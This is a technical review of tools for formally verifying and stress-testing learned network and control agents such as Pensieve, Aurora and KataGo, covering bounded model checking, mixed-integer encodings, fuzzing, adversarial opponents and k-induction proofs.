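Four tools for examining learned network controllers appeared between 2019 and 2021. Verily and whiRL, which share three authors, sent bounded queries to Marabou. A third tool translated Pensieve's network into a mixed-integer program, which general-purpose optimisation software can solve. The fourth, Metis, explains what a network does by building a simpler model of it.

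### Verily: single decisions and a one-state loop

Kazak and colleagues ran Verily on a laptop to test three agents: DeepRM, Pensieve and the congestion controller Custard. For DeepRM and Pensieve, they used the trained networks that the designers had released.

In the DeepRM tests, a small job needs one of the cluster's ten units of processor and one of its ten units of memory, for a single time step. A large job needs all ten units of both for 20 time steps. Kazak and colleagues described four situations in which the right decision is obvious:

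| Situation | Right decision | Verily's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Half the cluster is busy and five small jobs are waiting | Schedule one of them | Violated |
| The cluster is idle and one large job is waiting | Schedule it | Holds |
| The cluster is full and five small jobs are waiting | Wait | Violated |
| The cluster is full and five large jobs are waiting | Wait | Violated |

The queries took only a few seconds on average because each situation fixes most of DeepRM's inputs. The main inputs left free were the values in the images of resource use. Kazak and colleagues found that changing some of these values alone could trigger a bad decision, even though those values seem to matter only for displaying the cluster on a screen.

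The checks on Pensieve covered two decisions. Pensieve should choose the highest bitrate if one segment of the video is left, the buffer is quite full, and the recent segments all arrived quickly at high quality. It should choose the lowest if the buffer holds less than four seconds of video and the recent segments all arrived slowly at low quality.

Download speeds and times are not linearly related, so Kazak and colleagues split each property into 160 queries. Each query fixed the past download times and limited the past speeds to a realistic range for those times. A query took 40 seconds on average, so each property took about 100 minutes. Both properties were false. In 55 of the counterexamples to the first, Pensieve chose the lowest bitrate when it should have chosen the highest.

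The 160 queries did not cover every possible history of download times, so they could refute a property but not prove it.

The Custard test concerned liveness. Suppose that Custard controls the only sender on a link and that the sender is using a small part of the link's capacity. Custard should not stay at that rate forever. It would do so if some input x met all of these conditions:

- the sending rate has been constant throughout the recorded history;
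- packets have arrived at the same rate as the sender sent them;
- no packets have been lost and delays have not changed;
- the network's output leaves the rate as it is.

On a link with spare capacity, nothing would then change, so Custard would receive x again and make the same decision. Verily searched sending rates from 0 to 10⁹ megabits per second and delays from 0 to 100 milliseconds, and found no such input. It also found no counterexample when the sending and arrival rates could differ slightly. Each query took about a minute.

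Kazak and colleagues wrote that this result implied "the system's correctness", which is too strong. The result rules out only a loop of one state, so Custard could still alternate forever between two low rates or keep slowing down. It also applies only to a version of Custard retrained with ReLU, not to the original.

Verily therefore refuted five of the seven properties, and the other two held. None of the seven required the verifier to follow the agent through several different states. In the whiRL paper, Eliyahu and colleagues acknowledged that Verily's experiments covered only paths and loops of the minimum length, and so "boil down to traditional one-shot DNN verification". (DNN stands for deep neural network.)

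### Metis: a simpler model in place of the network

Meng, Wang and colleagues (2019) designed Metis, described in *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems*, to give network operators readable rules in place of a neural network that nobody could interpret, so that operators could debug and adjust the system. Amir and colleagues mention Metis alongside Verily as an approach to verifying learned agents in computer networking, although verification was not its aim.

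For agents that act on local information, such as Aurora and Pensieve, Metis produces a decision tree. The tree asks a series of simple questions about the input, such as whether the buffer is below a certain level, and each series of answers leads to an action. Metis builds it in three steps:

1. It runs the trained network and records the states it meets and the actions it takes. It then lets the tree act. Where the tree drifts away from the network's behaviour, the network takes over and supplies more examples.
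2. It resamples the examples so that the important decisions appear more often.
3. It prunes branches until the tree is small enough for a person to read.

The second step gives an example from state s a weight proportional to

V(s) − min Q(s, a′)

where V(s) is the total reward the network can expect from s onwards, Q(s, a′) is the total it can expect if it first takes action a′, and the minimum is over all actions. The weight is therefore large where the worst action would be very costly. When a player's buffer is almost empty, fetching a huge segment causes a long stall, so the tree needs to get that decision right. When the buffer and the connection are both moderate, choosing a slightly larger segment does little harm.

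Meng and colleagues report that the trees performed within 2 per cent of the original networks. Simplified versions of Pensieve and of a traffic scheduler called AuTO made decisions up to 27 times faster. For systems that plan across a whole network, such as those that choose routes, Metis instead identifies which connections between the parts matter most to performance.

None of these steps proves or refutes a property of the original network. The tree learns from states that the network visited, so the two may disagree on other states. In *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification*, Dethise, Canini and Narodytska (2021) object that the simpler model has fewer parameters and might not capture the original perfectly. A violation found in the tree might not occur in the network, but an engineer could check by running the network on the same input. A proof about the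 tree would apply to the deployed agent only if the operator deployed the tree itself. Eliyahu and colleagues list this strategy, known as policy extraction, among the ways to verify agents that do not rely on a deep network.

Metis did help raise a question that a verifier could settle. Meng and colleagues, and before them Dethise, Canini and a co-author, had observed that Pensieve hardly ever chose some of its six bitrates, even when conditions seemed ideal for them. These observations came from a limited set of recorded connections, so they could not show whether Pensieve would choose those bitrates under other conditions.

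### A mixed-integer encoding of Pensieve

Dethise and colleagues wrote Pensieve's network as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. They then searched for counterexamples with CPLEX, an optimisation program from IBM.

A ReLU neuron is not linear, but one whole-number variable is enough to describe it. Let v be the neuron's weighted sum. The encoding introduces two numbers y and s, neither of them negative, and a switch z that is either 0 or 1:

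v = y − s
if z = 1, then s = 0
if z = 0, then y = 0

The neuron's output is y. In the toy network at the input (1, 1), neuron h₁ receives 4, so z = 1, y = 4 and s = 0. Neuron h₂ receives −2, so z = 0, y = 0 and s = 2. Each switch z records whether its neuron is on or off, so in the worst case the solver must check the same 2ⁿ patterns as Marabou.

Pensieve's last layer applies softmax, which turns six scores into six probabilities. Softmax is not linear, but it keeps the scores in the same order, so Dethise and colleagues could leave it out and check which score was highest. They obtained the trained weights from Pensieve's designers and did not need to retrain the network, because its hidden layers already used ReLU. The network has about 110,000 parameters.

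They also wanted network operators to be able to write properties without training in formal verification. Their tool offers a few building blocks: an input equals a constant, lies in a range or belongs to a list of allowed values, or an output is the highest. It can also take each input's range from recorded data, which speeds up the search, but a proof that relies on such a range does not cover values outside it.

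Most of their queries started from one of two situations. In the first, the connection is steady, the buffer holds an average amount of video, and the right decision is clear. The second comes from real test data, and Pensieve gave high probabilities to several bitrates. Dethise and colleagues then let one group of inputs take any allowed value, as if the player had lost or mismeasured them, and asked whether Pensieve's preferred bitrate could change:

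| Inputs that may take any value | Steady connection | Uncertain decision |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes of the next segment | Cannot change | Cannot change |
| One download speed | Cannot change | Can change |
| Four most recent download times | Cannot change | Can change |
| All download times | No answer within an hour | Can change |
| All download speeds | Can change | Can change |
| Previous bitrate | Can change | Can change |

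All but one of the queries finished, each in between 7 and 13 seconds. Solving time can rise abruptly when more inputs are left free. With four download times free, the solver proved the property in about 7 seconds, but with all eight free it had found neither a proof nor a counterexample after an hour.

The proof in the first row implies that Pensieve's preference would stay the same in both situations even if the player reported that the next segment was as large at a medium bitrate as at the highest. This is awkward because a player should take some notice of how much data it is about to fetch.

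Dethise and colleagues also measured how much an attacker would have to alter the inputs to change the decision. When the attacker could alter all the inputs at once, the threshold was 8.1 per cent of each input's range on the steady connection and 4.2 per cent in the uncertain case. Each threshold combines a proof with a refutation, because smaller changes provably cannot change the decision and some change of about that size does. Finding these two thresholds took 21 and 16 seconds. The slowest search, in which the attacker could alter only the download speeds and times, took about nine minutes.

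Dethise and colleagues' most general result concerns 1,200 kilobits per second, one of the two bitrates that Pensieve almost never selected. They first set up ideal conditions for choosing it: a constant measured speed of 1,200 kilobits per second, a previous segment at the same bitrate, and a buffer that was neither especially full nor especially empty. The solver proved that 1,200 was never the most likely choice under these conditions. They then removed as many of the conditions as they could, and the proof still held when only the last four measured speeds were fixed at 1,200 and every other input was free.

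Their introduction makes the broader claim that no input at all makes this bitrate the most likely choice, but the conditions they describe support the narrower one. Pensieve may still select 1,200 occasionally, because it picks its bitrate at random according to the six probabilities.

The method becomes less exact for networks that do not use ReLU. Dethise and colleagues also encoded RL-Cache, an agent that decides which files a content delivery network should keep in its cache. Its activation function curves smoothly for negative inputs, so they replaced the curve with straight lines. They report that the difference was generally negligible in practice, but acknowledge that it weakens the guarantee. An UNSAT answer then proves that the approximation satisfies the property, but the real network might still violate it.

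### whiRL: Aurora over several steps

Each of the properties that Dethise and colleagues tested on Pensieve concerns one decision. Eliyahu and colleagues built whiRL to search longer runs, and tested four properties of Aurora on a single processor thread:

| Property | Class | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. On a clear line, Aurora does not keep its rate unchanged forever | Liveness | No counterexample for k up to 10 | Seconds |
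| 2. On a clear line, Aurora eventually raises its rate | Liveness | Violated at k = 2 | Seconds |
| 3. Under heavy packet loss with low delays, Aurora lowers its rate at once | Safety | Violated at k = 1 | Seconds |
| 4. If heavy loss with low delays persists, Aurora eventually lowers its rate | Liveness | No counterexample for k up to 8 | Seconds to hours; no answer after 24 hours for k = 9 and k = 10 |

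The first property is weak because a state violates it only if Aurora's output is exactly zero. An Aurora that lowered its rate by a tiny amount at every step would satisfy it. Aurora behaves similarly in the counterexample to the second property, where it repeatedly lowers its rate on a clear line until it reaches the minimum, and then stays there. A user would have a very slow connection on an almost empty link.

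Amir and colleagues later reported a proof that Aurora eventually raises its rate on a clear line. This proof and the original refutation cannot both be correct if they concern the same network and property. Using Reinfier, Yang and colleagues also found the property false, which supports the refutation.

In the counterexample to the third property, Aurora keeps its sending rate constant even though packet losses are high and fluctuating. Yang and colleagues later measured how heavy the losses must be before Aurora is certain to slow down. The property requires a reaction once all ten sending ratios are at least 2, but Reinfier could prove an immediate reaction only when all ten were at least 50.11.

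Yang and colleagues also calculated an upper bound on Aurora's output for sending ratios between 2 and 100. The lowest bound they could prove was 86. Under Aurora's formula for changing its rate, an output of 80 would triple the rate in one step, even though the link is already losing at least half its packets at these ratios.

The fourth property took much longer to check, probably because it lets the inputs vary more. The first two properties fix every sending ratio at 1 and let the other inputs vary by at most 0.02, so the verifier can determine in advance whether many neurons are on or off. The fourth allows any sending ratio of 2 or more. Its queries took seconds up to k = 3, minutes from k = 4 to k = 6, and hours for k = 7 and k = 8. Eliyahu and colleagues suggested that spreading the work over several processors would help. The bounded result is uncertain because Yang and colleagues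 reported a mistake in the encoding of this property.

### whiRL: a whole video at the lowest quality

Verily had shown that Pensieve could make a single bad choice on a fast connection. Eliyahu and colleagues used whiRL to check longer runs and found a more serious problem, which was that Pensieve could repeat that choice for an entire short video. whiRL found a violation for every k from 2 to 8. After the first segment, which the player had already downloaded at the second-lowest bitrate, Pensieve fetched all the others at the lowest.

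The reverse property, that Pensieve should not stay above the lowest bitrate throughout a very slow download, had no counterexample for the same values of k. This is compatible with Verily's finding that Pensieve can make a single wrong decision on a slow connection, because the whiRL property fails only if Pensieve keeps making the mistake. The running time rose from a few seconds at k = 2 to about an hour at k = 8.

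Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that the reward explains the difference. During training, it penalized Pensieve heavily whenever playback stalled, so Pensieve learned to be cautious on slow connections. The reward for using a fast connection fully was smaller. The researchers suggest that a reward that more strongly encouraged using the available capacity might correct this, but they did not test the idea.

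### One DeepRM result with two descriptions

whiRL also checked DeepRM in the same four situations as Verily, and again one property held and three did not. The counterexamples appeared at k = 1, and each property took several seconds. It is unclear which property held, however.

Eliyahu and colleagues number the properties in the same order as Verily's table. They report that whiRL verified property 1, which concerns a half-busy cluster with five small jobs waiting, but they describe the result in the words of property 2: if the cluster is idle and a single large job is waiting, DeepRM will schedule it. Yet they also list property 2 among the three violations.

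The description matches the results from Verily, which found that property 2 held and property 1 did not, but the number fits a later proof by Amir and colleagues. They showed that when the queue is full of identical jobs, DeepRM ranks scheduling the second job above waiting, however busy the cluster is. This implies property 1 but does not cover a queue with only one job. Amir and colleagues also give property 1 as the one that held, though they describe it in a third way, with five small jobs and an idle cluster.

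The two tools need not agree, because they examined different networks. Verily used the released version of DeepRM, whereas Eliyahu and colleagues trained a variant. Most likely, therefore, the description contains an error, and property 1 is true of the variant but false of the released version. Rerunning the published queries could settle the question.

### Altered networks, random choices and hand-picked thresholds

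Eliyahu and colleagues warn readers to take their negative results "with a grain of salt". The results depend on the training data and on how long training lasted, and some of the networks, such as the retrained ReLU version of Aurora, differ from the ones their designers published. Two networks with similar average rewards can behave differently in the rare situations a verifier is designed to find.

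whiRL also handles only deterministic agents, which always take the same action in the same state. The original Pensieve and DeepRM output probabilities and pick an action at random. This can make a long violation much less likely in practice. Suppose, for illustration, that Pensieve gives the lowest bitrate a probability of 0.6 at each of eight decisions. The deterministic version picks it all eight times, but the random version would do so less than 2 per cent of the time. Eliyahu and colleagues note that randomness can help an imperfect agent escape from bad behaviour in this way.

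Randomness also weakens the positive results. Even if whiRL verifies that the most likely action is never bad, the random version of the agent may still take a less likely action that is. A useful property of such an agent would have to limit how often it fails, and Eliyahu and colleagues left verifying such properties to future work.

Another limitation is the choice of thresholds in the properties, which Eliyahu and colleagues call "fairly ad hoc". A property of Aurora that holds for latency gradients up to 0.01 may fail at 0.011. Users can repeat the query with other values, as Yang and colleagues did when they found the threshold of 50.11. Eliyahu and colleagues hoped future tools would find the full range of inputs for which a property holds.

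Size was less of an obstacle for these agents. Eliyahu and colleagues listed 13 learned systems for computers and networks. Nine had fewer than 400 neurons, and the largest had about 1,500. They advised designers who want to verify an agent to choose piecewise-linear activation functions and to avoid inputs that depend on one another, such as Pensieve's download speeds and times. They left recurrent networks, which carry information over from earlier evaluations, to later work.

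### Properties as acceptance tests during training

Eliyahu and colleagues proposed using verified properties to decide when an agent has trained for long enough, just as software engineers often run a fixed set of acceptance tests before releasing a program. They tried this by checking Aurora's four properties repeatedly over seven training episodes and Pensieve's two over ten.

Aurora passed the tests for properties 1 and 4 after its first episode. It failed the other two at every point in training. Pensieve ended training satisfying one property, which it had also learned early. For these properties, "passed" means only that whiRL had shown that no short counterexample existed.

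Extra training did not fix any of the failures in these runs, so the experiment gives little support to longer training, one of the repairs that Eliyahu and colleagues suggest for a failed property. They think that the rewards penalised a few kinds of failure so heavily that the agents quickly learned to avoid them, while other failures were penalised too lightly for the agents to learn from. If so, the designer would need to change the reward or write a rule that overrides the agent. However, seven and ten episodes are too few to rule out that much longer training would help.

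Yang and colleagues later used verification to change the reward during training. Their program, Reintrainer, pauses training every few rounds to check the properties. If one is false, it looks for the strictest weaker version that the network satisfies. For example, a property might require the output to be above 0 for every positive input, when the verifier can prove only that it is above −5. Reintrainer uses the gap of 5 to set how strongly it penalises violations in the next rounds. If the provable bound then rises to −2, the network has moved closer to satisfying the property.

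They tested Reintrainer on six small control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. All of its final networks satisfied their properties, whereas ordinary training produced networks that broke them on three of the six tasks. Its average rewards were at least as high as those from ordinary training. Verification slowed training, from 197 to 878 seconds on a task in which a car must climb out of a valley.

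## Testing tools that search for failures without a solver

Testing tools can also look for failures by running the agent many times in a simulator. The tool chooses the starting conditions or the environment's responses, lets the agent act, and checks whether the run breaks the property. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) calls this falsification and describes it as effective at finding bugs but without any guarantee.

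A failing run refutes the property if the simulator behaves like the real environment, but Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* that failures found in simulators often do not carry over to the real system. As with all testing, finding no failure does not prove the property.

These tools suit agents that are too large for a solver. Unlike a solver, a simulator only evaluates the network once per step, so doubling the network's size roughly doubles the computation. The environment can also be any program. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) tested a driving agent with 1.5 million weights this way. Other researchers have attacked KataGo, a program for the board game Go that examines thousands of possible continuations before each move.

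### What a clean record is worth

Suppose an agent completes N test runs without a failure. If the runs are independent and the agent fails in a fraction p of them on average, the probability of seeing no failure is

(1 − p)^N

If an agent fails with probability p in each independent run, its chance of completing N runs without a failure is (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.001 and N = 2,995, this is just under 0.05, and it is lower still for any larger p. About 3,000 failure-free runs therefore bound the failure rate below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. In general, bounding the failure rate below p at this confidence level takes about 3/p failure-free runs, so a bound ten times lower takes ten times as many.

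The bound applies only to the distribution from which the tester drew the runs. If the tester sampled only fast connections, 3,000 clean runs give no bound for slow ones. The bound also assumes that the tester drew the runs at random, so a tool that picks its next test based on earlier results can't use this formula.

| Result | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Empty search | The runs tried | Failures in any other run |
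| Statistical bound | The failure rate over one distribution of runs | Rare failures, and frequent ones under other conditions |
| Bounded guarantee | Every run of up to k states in the model | Failures after state k |

Even a modest statistical bound can require a lot of testing. In 12 hours of random testing, Kang and colleagues' driving simulator completed about 2,380 runs, too few to bound the failure rate below 0.1 per cent even if none had failed. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) give the example of a car that must crash less than once in 100 million miles to be worth deploying, and estimate that testing it would take at least 100 million miles of driving. By the formula above, showing that the car meets this standard with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300 million miles without a crash.

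### Searching for rare failures

When failures are rare, a tool can find them sooner by concentrating on difficult situations. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied two such methods to the driving software of a commercial autonomous truck. Both found simulated collisions when vehicles merged or cut in, in cases where ordinary random simulation found none. One method trained a generative model to produce a varied set of failures. The other was adaptive stress testing, which trains a second agent, the adversary, to make the first one fail:

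1. The adversary chooses a disturbance, such as an error in the truck's sensor readings.
2. The simulator applies the disturbance and lets the system under test respond.
3. The simulator reports how likely the disturbance was and whether a failure has occurred.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm rewards the adversary for causing failures and for using likely disturbances, and the cycle repeats.

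The aim is to find the most likely failure, since a crash that requires many improbable events is of little use to an operator. A run's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so if the reward at each step is the logarithm of that step's probability, the most likely run has the highest total reward.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) used the method to find the most likely near mid-air collisions when a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system is in use. The method required no knowledge of the system's internal workings. Lee also described a version that compares two systems and looks for failures that occur in only one of them, which can show whether an update has introduced a new weakness.

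The reward for likely disturbances can also mislead the search. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, note that an adversary may learn to choose only likely disturbances and never reach a failure. In their simulation of a car approaching a pedestrian, Go-Explore found failures in scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods could not solve. If those other methods had found no failures there, the reason would have been a weak search. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that the method also tends to return accidents that no driver could have avoided and to find the same kinds repeatedly. They added knowledge about driving to the reward, which produced a wider range of useful failures.

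Uesato and colleagues used an agent's training history to find its failures. Early versions of an agent fail more often than the finished one, and often in related ways. They recorded which starting conditions made the earlier versions fail and used these records to train a small network to predict the probability of failure from a given start. To test the finished agent, they drew many random starts, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed.

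The researchers tried the guided search on a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. With random testing, the median agent of five fell about once in 110,000 runs. The guided search needed 33 runs to find a fall, while random testing would need about 330,000 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one, which is more runs than the researchers had used to train the agent.

This agent would pass the 3,000-run test about 97 per cent of the time, even though the property "the humanoid never falls" is false. The resulting bound would still be correct, because the agent's failure rate is far below 0.1 per cent.

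Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. One humanoid agent succeeded in all of these runs, although it could still fall under other starting conditions. Their main method has a similar weakness, because it depends on the finished agent failing in ways that resemble how earlier versions failed.

A guided search can also estimate a failure rate if the tester uses importance sampling to correct for choosing dangerous starts more often than they occur. If p(x) is how often start x occurs in the environment and q(x) is how often the tester chooses it, each failure from x counts as p(x)/q(x) failures. Suppose 1 per cent of starts are dangerous, and the agent fails from a tenth of those and never from the rest. A tester who chooses dangerous starts half the time will see about 50 failures in 1,000 runs. Each counts as 0.01/0.5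 = 0.02 of a failure, so the estimated rate is 50 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.1 per cent, which matches the true rate.

On the humanoid, this method needed about 15,000 runs to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95 per cent probability, whereas random testing needed about 510,000. The estimate can be badly wrong if the tester almost never chooses some starts from which the agent fails. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) derives error bounds that hold for such weighted estimates after a limited number of runs, which brings their guarantees closer to the simple bound for random testing.

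### Fuzzers for agents

Fuzzing is a standard way to test ordinary software: a program generates large numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes. For an agent, the input is usually the starting state of the environment. Kang and colleagues compared five fuzzers with plain random testing on three tasks, giving each method 12 hours and repeating every experiment five times. The table gives the average number of distinct crashes for random testing and for the strongest and weakest fuzzers overall:

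| Task | Weights in the agent | Random testing | MDPFuzz | SeqDivFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley | 134,000 | 5,731 | 5,861 | 1,048 |
| Walk on two legs over rough ground | 690,000 | 8,026 | 11,945 | 97 |
| Drive through a simulated city | 1.5 million | 157 | 291 | 77 |

Random testing came second on the first two tasks because it needs no time to choose the next test. The crash counts are a poor measure of variety, since two crashes count as distinct if they differ at all in starting state or course. On the city task, MDPFuzz's crashes fell into two groups of similar behaviour, while those from random testing fell into about six.

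Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a second, independently trained agent succeeded from the same start. This check excludes unavoidable crashes, but it also discards real faults that the two agents share.

Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, introduced the fuzzer that did best in this comparison. The original version works as follows:

1. Run the agent from a set of random starts. Change each start slightly and record how much the total reward changes.
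2. Pick a start, favouring those where a small change had a large effect, and alter it at random.
3. Run the agent from the altered start and record any crash.
4. If there was no crash, keep the altered start for further changes if it earned less reward than the one it came from, or if it led to an unfamiliar series of states.
5. Return to step 2.

MDPFuzz uses a statistical model to judge which series of states are unfamiliar. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Gotlieb and their co-authors (2024) rebuilt the tool, tested it on seven tasks and found that this model, the method's main novelty, did not help. A version without the model always found at least as many faults, and on a task based on aircraft collision avoidance it found 175 per cent more. They also found serious bugs in the original code. In one task, for example, it stored the final states of runs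 instead of the starting states, so the fuzzer was altering situations in which the run was already over. Kang and colleagues used an updated version of MDPFuzz for this reason.

Fuzzers can do worse than random testing when an agent rarely fails. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested four agents that failed between 56 and 226 times in 100,000 random runs. On a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, random testing needed an average of 492 runs to find the first failure, while the fuzzer MDPFuzz needed 2,341. Every successful run on this task earns the same reward, so a fuzzer can't use the reward to tell which starting states came close to failure.

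Lin and colleagues used knowledge of the task instead of the reward. Their method spreads its tests evenly but begins with the hardest starting states, such as a cart moving fast near the edge of its allowed range. It found the first failure on the pole task in 63 runs. On the valley task, MDPFuzz was faster, taking 96 runs against 444. The best search therefore depends on where an agent's failures lie, which a tester cannot know in advance.

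### Opponents trained to beat a fixed agent

In a game, the opponent is part of the agent's environment, so a tester can search for failures by looking for an opponent that beats the agent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a recent method that searches directly for game situations in which an agent plays badly, without training an opponent. The best-known results come from training an opponent, which is slower.

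Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They kept KataGo's weights fixed and let the opponents learn only from their own moves, so that they would exploit KataGo without imitating it. The opponents could also query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained opponent would lose every game, so training started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the opponents improved.

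The first successful opponent got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. The researchers added a rule to prevent this and repeated the attack. The new opponent let KataGo surround a group of its stones, then surrounded KataGo's stones in turn. KataGo had many chances to defend them but did not.

This opponent won 95.7 per cent of 1,052 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays far better than any human. It still won 72 per cent when KataGo searched 10 million. Yet the opponent loses to amateurs. KataGo's long record of wins showed only how it played against the kinds of opponent it had met, including copies of itself in training.

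Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo's developers had already implemented the first by adding positions from the attack to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo and training its opponent for nine rounds. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. They then trained new opponents against each program. With 65,536 positions searched per move, the new opponents won 56 per cent of games against the version with added positions, 42 per cent against the version from the nine rounds, and 78 per cent against the vision transformer.

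Defending against a known attack was much easier. The version with added positions never lost to the original opponent, and after nine rounds KataGo could beat all the opponents from earlier rounds. More search also helped in some cases. One new opponent was trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing power spent on the defended program. It won 81 per cent of games when the defended program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when that program searched 4,096.

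The nine rounds also showed that a failed attack can make an agent look more robust than it is. The opponents trained in rounds five, six and eight did fairly poorly against the versions of KataGo they were meant to beat, but the opponent from round nine beat all of those versions, even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier opponents had probably got stuck during training, and that those versions of KataGo were no more robust than the final one.

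## Proof by k-induction and by invariants

To prove a safety property for runs of any length, a verifier has to rule out a move from good states to a bad one at any step. One way to do this is k-induction, which Amir and colleagues added to bounded search in whiRL 2.0. Like bounded model checking, k-induction comes from circuit design. In *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000) asked when a tool can stop increasing k and conclude that the property holds.

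### The base case and the step

For a safety property, call a state good if it is not bad. k-induction proves the property if the verifier returns UNSAT for both of these queries:

- **Base case:** is there a run with a bad state among its first k states?
- **Step:** is there a sequence of k good states, starting anywhere in S, whose next state is bad?

In the notation of the earlier queries, they are

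Base case: Run(x₁, …, xₖ) ∧ (B(x₁) ∨ … ∨ B(xₖ))
Step: T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ, xₖ₊₁) ∧ ¬B(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬B(xₖ) ∧ B(xₖ₊₁)

The base case is the bounded query for safety. The step query omits the condition I(x₁), so it covers failures that could begin at any point in a run.

Together, the two UNSAT answers rule out a bad state after any number of steps. If a run did reach a bad state, then by the base case at least k states would come before the first one, all of them good. The last k of these, followed by the bad state, would satisfy the step query, which the verifier has shown to be unsatisfiable.

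With k = 1, k-induction is ordinary mathematical induction. Sheeran and colleagues give the example of a circuit whose three bits pass their values round in a ring, starting from 1, 0, 0. The property to prove is that exactly one bit is on at any time. Passing the values round never changes how many bits are on, so k = 1 is enough to prove it.

A larger k helps when a good state that no run can reach leads directly to a bad one. The sequence must then contain more consecutive good states before it reaches a bad one, which rules out more false alarms. Each extra step requires another copy of the network.

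If the step query returns SAT, the property may still be true. The query lets sequences start in any state, which may include states that no run can reach, so the counterexample may be spurious. It refutes the property only if a run can reach its first state.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the state is a single number x, and the agent's network computes a(x) = −2·ReLU(x). The next state is x + a(x), so a positive number changes sign, while zero and negative numbers stay the same. Runs start between 0 and 1, and every state below −5 is bad.

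The system is safe because every run stays between −1 and 1. Bounded search returns UNSAT for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and never finishes. Computing the sets of reachable states would show that they stop growing after the second state, but the bounded queries check only for bad states and do not detect this.

Induction fails with k = 1 because the good state 6 leads to the bad state −6, but it succeeds with k = 2. Negative states don't change, so a good state can lead to a bad one only if it is above 5. Every next state is zero or less, so the second of two consecutive good states can't be above 5 and can't lead to a bad state. The step query therefore returns UNSAT, and so does the base case query for the first two states.

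The proof needs the requirement that the earlier states be good. Without it, there are sequences of every length that end in a bad state, because the state −6 leads to itself. Sheeran and colleagues added this requirement to improve the first version of their algorithm, which could take more steps to reach a proof.

### A liveness query that also sets a deadline

For liveness, Amir and colleagues use a single query:

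T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ)

This is the bounded liveness query with l = 1, except that the sequence may start in any state. If the answer is UNSAT, every stretch of k states contains a good one, which proves the liveness property without a base case.

This result is stronger than liveness because it sets a deadline, which makes it a safety property, and because it holds even for starting states that no run reaches.

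The query therefore can't prove a liveness property that is true but has no deadline. Consider a counter that can start at any whole number, falls by 1 at each step, and stays at 0 once it gets there. Every run reaches 0. But a run that starts at k passes through k states before reaching 0, so the query returns SAT for every k. The search for loops never refutes the property either, because no run enters a loop without reaching 0.

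The usual way to prove a property without a deadline is to find a ranking function, a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever. In the example, the counter is one. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Newell and colleagues, 2024) combined this idea with k-induction to check a neural network that steers a simulated spacecraft towards another one for docking. Distance alone cannot serve as the ranking function, because it can rise while the craft is moving away, so they checked that, k steps later, either the distance or the speed has fallen by more than a fixed small amount. Speed cannot fall forever, so the craft must at some point move closer.

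Mandal and colleagues covered positions up to 25 metres away and velocities up to 0.2 metres per second in each direction, and split this space into 71 regions. In each region they raised k from 1 until Marabou returned UNSAT. It did so in every region, with k between 1 and 12 and a median of 3. Half the regions took less than two seconds, and the slowest took 72 minutes. Regions close to the target were harder than distant ones.

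Mandal and colleagues could not complete the proof with their original agent. It had two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and in many regions they found counterexamples at every k they tried. In one counterexample, the agent steered the craft steadily away from the target and turned round only after many steps. For the proof, they reduced each hidden layer to 20 neurons and changed the reward to favour a direct approach.

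Even so, the result does not prove that the craft docks. That would also require showing that the craft keeps getting closer once it has begun to approach, which they left to future work. The argument also assumes that the craft stays within the positions and velocities they checked.

### Alternating the two searches

A user does not know in advance whether a property is true, so whiRL 2.0 tries to refute it and to prove it in turn:

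1. Start with k = 1.
2. Send the bounded query. If the answer is SAT, the property is false, and the tool returns the run that breaks it.
3. Otherwise, send the induction query. If the answer is UNSAT, the property is proved.
4. Otherwise, increase k by 1 and go back to step 2, unless time has run out.

In the one-dimensional example, the tool would send four queries. At k = 1, the bounded query returns UNSAT and the induction query returns SAT. At k = 2, both return UNSAT.

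Results on ordinary software suggest that the induction query is worth adding. Brain and colleagues tested several methods on 143 short programs with loops, allowing 15 minutes for each. Bounded search alone proved 36 programs correct and found counterexamples in 38. With induction, the tool proved 49 correct and still found all 38 counterexamples.

### Leaving inputs free

Amir and colleagues' over-approximation, in which the user frees inputs that seem irrelevant to the property, works with either kind of query.

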